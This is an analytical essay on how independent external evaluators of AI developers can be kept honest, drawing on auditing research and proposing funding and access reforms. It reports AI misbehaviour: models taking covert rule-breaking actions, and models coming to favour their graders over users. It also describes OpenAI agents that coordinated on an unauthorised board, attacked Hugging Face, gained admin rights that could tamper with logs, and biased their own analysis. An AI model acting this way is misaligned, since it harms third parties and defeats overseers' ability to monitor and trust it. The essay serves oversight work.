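Apollo Research may have to judge the results of work it contributed to at OpenAI. According to its *About Apollo*, it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and worked with the company in 2025 to study training meant to prevent scheming. The joint paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), reported that this training reduced the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers measured this on 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, so they took seriously the risk of fitting the fix to the test. OpenAI afterwards renewed the partnership. The first claim Apollo is now to assess is that OpenAI's training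 did not incentivise subversion, and the models in question may have gone through some descendant of the training that Apollo helped to study.

There are good reasons not to overstate this concern. Apollo's part was to stress-test the training, which is closer to assessing than to advising. Apollo also lists joint findings that must have been uncomfortable for OpenAI, including that models can come to favour the preferences of whatever grades them over users' instructions as reinforcement learning proceeds. And the earlier work is much of what qualifies Apollo for the job. But Apollo's reputation is also tied to that work. Apollo's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* includes praise from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who ranks the joint investigations among the most consequential research now under way. Apollo would need some detachment to report that the training it studied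 with OpenAI had made matters worse.

*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out part of Apollo Research's policy on conflicts of interest. It forbids payment that depends on results, outside grants or investments from companies that Apollo evaluates, and work that would misrepresent Apollo's research. It also excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. None of the published rules covers people who review their own earlier work. Apollo could extend the rule on financial interests to them, so that nobody who worked on the 2025 training study decides whether OpenAI's training passes.

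## How evaluators are chosen and paid

Having a second organisation check a fix helps only if the host can't choose a lenient one. Nothing currently stops a host from doing so. Anthropic and OpenAI each decide which outside groups to admit, on what terms and whether to invite them back, and sometimes they pay them too. This is how auditing normally works. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. They then ran an experiment in which the audited firms didn't hire their own auditors.

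### The reward for leniency

An evaluator who hopes for another invitation has a reason to be lenient even if nobody at the host asks for it. Let $V$ be the value of the next engagement to the evaluator, $p_L$ the chance of getting it after a lenient report and $p_H$ the chance after a harsh one. Leniency is then worth

$$V(p_L - p_H).$$

Suppose an evaluator's next engagement is worth $2 million, and the host would renew 90% of the time after a mild report and 60% of the time after a harsh one. A mild report is then worth $600,000 more to the evaluator in expectation. This incentive exists even if the host never makes a threat, as long as it prefers some reports to others and is free to act on that preference.

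Rules about fees reduce $V$, but not to zero, because $V$ also includes access, prestige and interesting work. Credit ratings offer some evidence that the size of the stake matters. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business to lose.

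Letting a host choose its evaluator can bias the evidence even if every evaluator ignores this reward. If five honest groups' estimates of the same risk followed a bell curve, a host that could foresee them and hired the group with the lowest estimate would get, on average, a figure 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. With two groups, the gap would be 0.56 standard deviations. No host can foresee estimates that well, but evaluators publish a lot, so a company can usually tell which of them are more worried than others.

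### Lying and sincere bias

An auditor can misreport a figure knowingly, but can also come to believe the client's preferred answer. Don Moore, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argued that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. They called the process moral seduction. Accounting rules leave room for judgement, and the auditor hears the client's reasons daily but never meets the investors who might be harmed. A small concession one year becomes the starting point for the next year's audit. By the time the sums are large, objecting would mean admitting that the previous audit was wrong too.

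*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others that they worked for an outside party doing business with it. The first group was on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts complied with the rules. The auditors had no real client and no contract to gain, so imagining the relationship was enough to shift their judgments. In a related experiment, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) paid people for the accuracy of their private valuations of a company, and the valuations still favoured the side they had been representing.

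These judgements were about invented companies and were made without the lawsuits and colleagues that might restrain a real auditor, so the 30% is a poor guide to the size of the effect in practice. But the distinction between lying and sincere bias matters when choosing a remedy, because the threat of exposure may deter a liar but does much less to deter someone who thinks they are right. Changing whom the evaluator works for, or having somebody else look at the same evidence, is more promising for sincere bias.

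AI evaluators seem more exposed to sincere bias than to deliberate misreporting, which was mostly the problem in Gujarat. Much of their evidence is ambiguous, as METR found at Anthropic, and their public reputations would suffer badly if someone caught them inventing results.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in this study chose and paid a private firm to do the audit. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, some auditors evidently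 weren't taking all the measurements. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but doing one properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to enrol all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of these for a new system, which ran for two years from 2009:

1. The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to accept the result.
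2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

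To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the re-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided by the standard deviation of the re-check readings. They averaged these differences separately for water and air, then took the mean of the two:

$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{water}} + \Delta_{\text{air}}}{2}.$$

A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the re-checks on average. A negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution.

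The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could measure the auditors' honesty under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. For suspended particles, a common air pollutant, auditors reported 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. The colleges found 59% of plants over the limit, compared with the 7% auditors had reported. The table shows the gap between audits and re-checks for all pollutants together.

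| Gap between audits and re-checks | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings within the limit | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Extra readings just below the limit | 27.0 points | 8.5 points |
| Average reading, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system than under the old one. So the reform didn't work by attracting firms that were more honest, and unintentional errors probably don't explain the old readings. These firms could measure pollution accurately, and did so much more often when they had a financial reason to.

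About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the comparison group. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The changes in air pollution and in the share of readings within the limits were too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11.

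Honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator was ready to act on them. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because they had the most to fear. The regulator seldom cut off a plant's electricity or threatened to close it for being slightly over the limit, but it did so in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit.

The experiment shows the combined effect of the four measures but not the effect of each one, because every plant in the new system got all four. The sample was too small to test them separately. Two findings hint that accuracy pay and re-checks each helped. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Auditors who had recently had a re-check became more accurate even at plants outside the new system, perhaps because they suspected that re-checks could happen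 there too. Neither finding comes from a randomised comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time.

The design rules out the explanation that auditors became honest because they were better off. A firm working under both systems had the extra income whichever plant it was auditing, but it reported differently depending on who had hired it. Duflo and colleagues also argue, from theory more than from their data, that each measure depends on the others. If plants still choose their auditors, they can shop for a lenient one even when the fee is flat, and a reputation for leniency remains valuable despite the re-checks. If auditors are randomly assigned but the fee is too low, they cannot afford to take the measurements. Higher pay without checks gives them no added reason to report accurately.

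They presented the reform partly as a test of the claim that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. But these auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, while Apollo Research's team will spend four months at OpenAI. We can therefore learn a good deal from the experiment about auditors misreporting readings for pay, but little about the sympathy that builds up over a long stay.

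### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Medicine has much more data on how funding relates to study results, though hardly any of it is experimental. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review of 75 papers for the Cochrane Collaboration, compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with those that had other funders.

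Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions agreed with their results less often (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). On harms the estimate was 1.37, but the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to show whether sponsored and independent studies differed.

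The sponsored studies were no worse by the usual measures of quality, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, and their blinding was somewhat better. A reader using a standard checklist would therefore have missed the difference.

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) looked at trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another and found that 90% of the company-sponsored ones favoured the sponsor's drug. Nobody assigned sponsors at random, so companies might have sponsored trials of better drugs, but that can't explain everything, because three drugs can't all be better than one another. A sponsor can get such results without falsifying any measurements, by choosing the rival's dose or the outcome to measure.

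These ratios don't apply to AI, because a drug company often designs and analyses the trial itself, which is more control than a host has over METR or Transluce. But as in drug trials, a company can affect the answer through the study's design. It can do this before the work starts by choosing which model, risk or training run an outsider examines, even if the evaluator's methods are impeccable.

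### Who pays the AI evaluators

Of the current evaluators, METR is in the best position to refuse a host's money. In August 2026 it reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, for work that includes risk assessments and incident investigations. With that much from donors, METR could still pay its staff if it lost a host, but donors could not replace the access it would lose.

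In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has only such authority over Anthropic as Anthropic can revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges suggests that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

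Gyges goes too far in flatly denying that METR is independent. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold, which a captive evaluator is unlikely to have done. But Gyges is right that METR's authority is revocable, and fundraising won't change that. The social ties also show that the field is small, and anyone who wanted to replace METR would be recruiting from much the same circle of people.

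The other evaluators' arrangements vary more. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI but relies on it for computing. Apollo's conflict-of-interest rules would still allow a flat fee for an evaluation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is one of Anthropic's named evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum lists SecureBio, METR and Transluce among the early adopters of the AEF-1 standard.

Computing credits are harder to judge than cash. Credits that an evaluator spends only on testing the host's model are a work expense. Credits that it can also spend on its other research are closer to a gift, and they cost the developer less than their face value. Evaluators could address this by publishing how many credits they received from each developer and what they used them for.

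Goodfire's product is the platform it will use at OpenAI. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without being acquired. The refusal is decent evidence of independence, but a firm that knows what its host would pay for it has an unusually strong interest in the host's good opinion. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals, has a financial stake in Goodfire because it joined the $50 million funding round that Goodfire announced in April 2025. If the work at OpenAI goes well, it would be natural for Goodfire to sell its tools to other developers.

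### Anthropic and Accenture

Accenture has the largest commercial ties. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the embedded work, which includes attacking new models to find weaknesses, assessing alignment and testing safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the work directly, though it says the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet.

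Anthropic and Accenture already had close commercial ties. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that they were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, Anthropic's model. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers were to use Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, in its largest deployment. The companies also planned joint products for banks, hospitals and governments, and a centre, funded by both, to design more. In a separate announcement, Anthropic names Accenture among the consultancies in its Claude Partner Network and says it continues to invest in "the programs, funding, and teams" that support these partners.

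It's hard to see how Accenture could meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on "other significant commercial business". If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe to use in hospitals, another part of Accenture would have trouble selling Claude to hospitals.

Anthropic says that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform the evaluations, and that there is "no settled system" for funding independent evaluation. It also says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so it wants outsiders who can see the material and report reasoned conclusions. Few organisations could supply enough of these people quickly, and a consultancy that can hire and train at scale is an obvious candidate. Accenture is only one of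 several evaluators, so the public won't depend on it alone.

An evaluation's independence depends on how much the people who write the report stand to lose, so Accenture's size may offer little protection. Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even $200 million a year, a fifth of the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest, would be about 0.3% of the total. But Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, well under 1% of its worldwide revenue, and the Houston partners who handled the account still depended on it heavily. Accenture could reduce the problem by keeping Faculty's pay and promotions independent of sales of Claude, and by not showing draft reports to the business group.

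Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) noted that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. Accenture therefore has less to lose by offending either company, but it still has an interest in persuading businesses that frontier AI is ready for them to buy.

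### Could the Gujarat reforms work for AI?

Pooled funding is the easiest reform to copy because it doesn't require many evaluators or many hosts. Each developer would pay a fixed amount into a fund, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing, and the fund would pay the evaluators. American public companies already pay a levy to fund the body that oversees their auditors. AI companies have pooled money too, though on a small scale. In 2023 the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropies committed more than $10 million to a shared fund for safety research.

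Enough money is available. Anthropic's expected spending on the Accenture partnership averages at least $200 million a year, more than METR's donors committed in the first half of 2026. But a fund with only a handful of contributors would rely on each for a large share of its money, so one that dislikes a report could threaten to leave. Contributions would therefore have to be binding for several years, and the fund's board would have to be outside the developers' control. The AI Evaluator Forum similarly calls for funding that evaluators can count on after an unflattering finding.

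But paying evaluators from a pool removes only the money from $V$. If the host still picks the evaluator, $p_L$ and $p_H$ still differ, and an evaluator who wants to come back still gains from being lenient. If someone other than the host assigns evaluators, the two probabilities become equal.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms to draw from in the first year, but Anthropic and OpenAI have named only six evaluators between them, each with its own specialism. A lottery to choose someone to assess biological risks might contain one name. A lottery isn't essential, though, because the reward for leniency depends on the host's freedom to choose its evaluator, and an outside body that appointed the best one available would remove that freedom just as well. Once there are enough evaluators, choosing among them at random would add protection against favouritism by the appointing body.

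Hosts would reasonably object to letting strangers near their models' weights. OpenAI already approves each member of Transluce's team. But a host with an unlimited right to refuse people on security grounds would again be choosing its own evaluators. Each host could instead have a small number of refusals and give the appointing body written reasons for each. Appointments should also last longer than one audit season. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and an AI developer's systems take at least as long to learn.

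Re-checks suit some kinds of AI evidence well because a model checkpoint stays the same, whereas a plant's emissions could change in the ten days between the audit and the re-check. Re-checking one report in five would achieve little when evaluators produce only a few reports a year, so it would be better to sample within each report. If an evaluator has judged 2,000 transcripts for signs of deception, a second group could judge a random 400 without seeing the first group's verdicts. If the first group had flagged 20 of those 400 and the second flagged 32, the difference would need explaining. This catches sincere bias as well as lying, if the second group doesn't share the first group's outlook.

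That condition is hard to meet in a field where many people know each other. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the re-checks never directly audited the plants in the study, but Duflo and colleagues still worried that they might begin colluding with the auditors over a longer period. The closest equivalent to these colleges would be university or government teams that don't compete for embedded work. They would also pose a weaker threat than the colleges did, since striking off one of six evaluators would remove a sixth of the supply. Concern for reputation may partly compensate, because a public disgrace would badly hurt an evaluator with few possible hosts. Still, Duflo and colleagues caution that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States haven't kept reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

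Accuracy pay is the least suitable option. If it worked for pollution, that was because a second team can measure a pollutant's concentration. Nobody can measure again whether a model poses a low risk of catastrophe, and a bonus for agreeing with a second opinion would reward evaluators for guessing what their colleagues will say. Such a bonus might also breach the Forum's rule against rewards that depend on findings, although that rule was presumably written for a different kind of bonus.

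Developers could start a funding pool and pay for re-checks now without giving up much. They would give up more by letting someone else choose the evaluator, and the plants in Gujarat accepted that because a regulator told them to. Anthropic, which says it would prefer pooled funding, could offer to pay into a fund that another body runs and to admit whichever qualified team that body sends.

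## How the host's control of access shapes the evidence

Even an evaluator whom the host neither chose nor paid would have to ask the host for almost everything. The records are on its servers, the models run on its computers, and the people who understand both work for it. A host that wants a favourable report can therefore agree to a narrow question, or supply records in which little went wrong, without putting pressure on anyone. A host can also distort the evidence by accident, because busy engineers tend to hand over whatever is easiest to export.

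### From the company's systems to a conclusion

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a company's AI agents conceal what they are doing. The evidence is in the records of a very large number of agent runs, and some of it can be lost at several points before the evaluator's report is written. The evaluator and the company agree on a question, which may cover only one model or one month. An employee searches the records and exports those that look relevant. The evaluator reads as many as time permits and asks staff about entries that make no sense. Ideally, the evaluator also puts the model back in the same situation to see what it does, but this is possible only if the company makes the model available.

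These losses multiply. If the agreed dates cover 60% of the relevant incidents, the export contains 70% of those, and the evaluator has time to find half of the exported incidents, the evaluator sees 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21% of the relevant incidents. Someone who knew these percentages could correct for the losses, but usually nobody knows them, including the host. The missing incidents also probably differ from the ones the evaluator sees. For example, an employee who searches for known signs of concealment will export the clumsy attempts and miss the successful ones.

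A host can also change the system while outsiders are studying it, as Meta did with Facebook's news feed during a study of the 2020 US election.

### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident is the best illustration of these limits because the investigators published the conditions they worked under in detail. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was contracting with METR. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free model access.

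OpenAI limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the team read were from 7 July or later. Three of the team's seven questions were about basic facts, such as which models had taken part. The other four were about the order of events, how far the agents had collaborated, what reasoning they had followed, and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. The two sides agreed to leave out everything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

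The team first visited from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July, and returned on 5 and 6 August. Across the two visits, it worked with about 285 transcripts, which record everything an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI had assembled them by searching for signs of intrusion. After the team pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited it back on 15 and 16 August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team had already seen. OpenAI had found these with a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board.

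With the fuller data, the investigators learned that a word that kept appearing in the messages was an agent's name. Until the third visit, they had thought it referred to a phase of some project. Records chosen for signs of intrusion are also a poor basis for estimating how many agents stayed out of the attack, which in this case was roughly 500 of the 1,200 on the board. But the team couldn't repeat some of its earlier experiments on the full data, so parts of the report still rely on the smaller set.

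About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, which the team could not query. The team also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure for data, though OpenAI supplied more several times when asked. The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about the incident and how the company had assembled the data.

Nobody could have read all this in six days. Many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that the team didn't notice for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences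 between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, the analysis didn't make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. METR didn't catch the model lying in its analysis but isn't confident that METR would have caught a lie.

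### What the limits ruled out

The investigators could establish what the agents did, roughly when, and what reasons they wrote down at the time, but not why the models were inclined to behave that way, which is probably what people most need to know about the next model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the incident arose much earlier in development than the final model, the version outsiders usually test. The inquiry's terms excluded that earlier period.

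Investigators would need to look at the training itself to find a cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data with AI classifiers, for example to learn how often similar incidents occurred during training. It also wants ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. Neither the searches nor the ablation tests were possible at OpenAI that summer.

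The ban on querying the research model also ruled out evidence from new experiments. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes training the model to believe that hacking outside companies will lead to an investigation and perhaps its own deletion, then testing whether it still attacks. Another experiment would test whether the model would give up reward to be deployed. Transcripts cover only the situations that occurred, so they can't show what the model would have done in others.

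The date limit also weakened the evidence from within the permitted period. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, as the company had said publicly, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that stored the messages, so they could have deleted or edited some. Reading the agents' transcripts from that week would be the obvious way to check, but those were out of scope. METR thinks it unlikely that agents materially altered the messages but cannot rule it out.

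OpenAI had reasons for some of this. It said that after the incident it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and barred its own researchers from using it too. It told the team that there wasn't enough time or computing power to reconstruct the exact time of every action. Its own investigation was still under way, and the staff who could answer questions were dealing with the emergency. Cutting off access to a model that had just attacked another company was sensible, but it isn't clear why nobody could have queried it under close supervision once the emergency was over.

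Critics thought the team far too small and the scope far too narrow, and some asked why no outsider had examined the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Others objected to using a participant in the attack to analyse it, or said that investigators who relied on OpenAI's goodwill for access couldn't be independent. The complaint about scope matters most, since more people or time wouldn't have helped answer a question that the terms excluded. The complaint about goodwill has some support from the investigators themselves. METR disclosed that it was aware a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its substantive conclusions.

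OpenAI extended the inquiry twice and supplied the data that exposed the limits of its first selection, which a host that wanted to mislead would be unlikely to do. But the team got the fuller data because OpenAI chose to share it, and another host might not.

### The November pilots and "employee-like access"

OpenAI's pilots give evaluators more time than the summer inquiry did, and some access to training. OpenAI says evaluators get "some of the same" resources its researchers use, matched to what each evaluation needs. The main terms, several of which Mowshowitz quotes from the announcement, are listed below.

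| Assessor | Subject | Access | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, researchers who can give context | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it hasn't approved |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in training | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | One training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind |
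| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI decides on each further request |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Whether this amounts to employee-like access depends on what access one thinks employees have. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use, NPR reported. That is probably more than most of OpenAI's staff can get. But employees can also read a colleague's message about a strange result, open the document it mentions, and ask the person who wrote it. The pilots offer deep access in chosen areas but little of this freedom to explore, and critics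 mostly object to the lack of that freedom.

Broad access matters because evaluators can't request a record they don't know exists. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who "tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't yet on the approved list, and that there is a way to turn informal remarks into official statements.

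Under Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. There's a fair argument for this rule, since people misremember and gossip, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. In effect, the rule makes a conversation a lead to follow rather than evidence. But some of the most useful remarks, such as that nobody reads a certain kind of alert, are hard to confirm without the company's help, and the company has little reason to confirm them.

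Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in October, had been its technical contact for the summer investigators. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise". Korbak has a grievance against OpenAI, but has seen more closely than most people how such an inquiry depends on what the company supplies.

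Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing what it meant. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI read the terms as limiting the entire assessment to "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, head of research at OpenAI, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give, and that discussions were continuing. Nightingale's researchers sided with Apollo, saying the access offered was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

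If Meinke's description is accurate, Nightingale is right. One of Apollo's four claims is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A slice of one model's training contains no internal use, so even the most skilled evaluators could not use it to support that claim. It could better support the claim that training didn't incentivise subversion, but only for that slice.

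OpenAI may have meant the first stage of Apollo's work to be narrow, since Chen used the word "initial" and the company had said from the start that there would be two stages. However, it had promised more than one model for that stage, along with monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. Because the terms used words like "selected" and "relevant", both sides could sign them and expect different things. METR's alignment assessment is narrower on paper, but its terms specify which training run it covers. Apollo had warned in its September principles that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without the necessary access. Its agreement with OpenAI let it explain its limits publicly, and the public learned of the dispute in December, when there was still time to widen the access.

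### When people know that someone is watching

Wider access would not remove every distortion, because people may behave differently when they know an outsider is studying them, an effect social scientists call reactivity. Engineers might answer alerts faster while the evaluator is in the building, or tidy up an incident report they know an outsider will read. Some of this is good for safety, at least during the visit, but it makes the visit a bad guide to an ordinary week.

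The most famous evidence for reactivity is weaker than its reputation. In the 1920s, researchers varied the lighting at Western Electric's Hawthorne factory near Chicago. Textbooks reported that output rose whether the lights went up or down, because the workers were responding to the attention. Steven Levitt and John List (2011) recovered the original data, which scholars had thought lost, and found no such pattern. The experimenters had changed the lighting on Sundays, and output rose on Mondays even when the lighting hadn't changed. Levitt and List did find hints of a subtler effect, since output seemed to respond more to the experimenters' lighting changes than to changes in daylight.

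Better evidence comes from a Canadian hospital, where Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues (2014) used electronic sensors to record how often people used soap and sanitiser dispensers. Dispensers within sight of a hygiene auditor got about three times as much use as those out of sight, and the increase began after the auditor arrived. An auditor who relied on observation alone would have badly overestimated how often people cleaned their hands. Nobody has measured anything comparable at an AI company, and responding to an alert isn't much like washing one's hands, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

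People can also move their discussions to where an outsider won't look. Google's staff did this with lawyers and regulators in mind, holding sensitive conversations in chats that the company's systems deleted after a day. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, criticised how far it had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. If evaluators got access to OpenAI's internal messages, as Von Arx wants, some of the franker conversations would probably move to phone calls. The access would still be useful, because people can't run a large company by phone and evaluators could still read older messages.

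Fear makes self-censorship worse. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to OpenAI's oversight bodies shortly after the company dismissed all three from its safety staff. They said OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what the rules on working with outside organisations now were. They no longer worked with those colleagues and had their own case to make, but an employee who has just seen the investigators' main contact lose their job will think carefully before offering an evaluator an unsolicited opinion, whatever the reason for the dismissal.

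Some security measures add to the host's influence over the evidence. Charnock and colleagues reasonably suggest supervising evaluators, but if a company supervisor sits in on an evaluator's conversation with an employee, the company hears what the employee says. A workable compromise might be to supervise evaluators' computer use but let them speak with employees privately.

### Access parity and reasons for refusal

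Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the same access as the host's internal risk staff. They also propose that the host grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell the evaluator the reason.

US federal law requires nuclear power plants to give their resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual identification, security and radiation precautions. The inspectors don't have to justify each request for access. The rule works partly because the government enforces it. No AI evaluator can yet count on that support, but the wording would transfer easily to AI evaluation.

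Parity has two advantages over a negotiated list. Both sides can settle arguments over a document by asking whether an employee doing this job would have it. Parity also extends automatically to new systems the company builds, whereas a list signed in November may be out of date by January.

Parity also limits evaluators to what the company's own staff can see, so a company whose risk staff see little would owe its evaluators equally little. Parity wouldn't have let METR query the model at the centre of the July incident, because OpenAI's own researchers couldn't query it either. Evaluators therefore need a way to ask for something that nobody inside currently has, and a host that refuses should have to explain both why the access would be risky and why the question isn't worth answering.

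Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI partly meets the demand for reasons. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This takes little effort and lets readers judge a refusal for themselves. Written reasons from the host would improve the arrangement, because a request that would expose customers' data calls for a different response from one that would take three engineers a week. In the second case, the evaluator could offer to wait or to take a smaller sample.

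A record of refusals can't include requests that nobody thought to make. A host could help by giving evaluators an index of its relevant systems, datasets and regular meetings, even if it won't open all of them. The record should also cover disagreements about scope, which have the same effect for the reader as refusals. In a dispute like Apollo's, a company may say that it hasn't declined anything and is giving the access it had always intended.

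### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states its argument in its title and raises the question of how to ensure that the results of access are useful. In the summer inquiry, for example, the team eventually had the vast majority of the relevant transcripts, but its main difficulty then was finding out what was in them. Access gives evaluators the chance to collect evidence, but how far that evidence supports a conclusion depends on how they chose it and what they checked it against.

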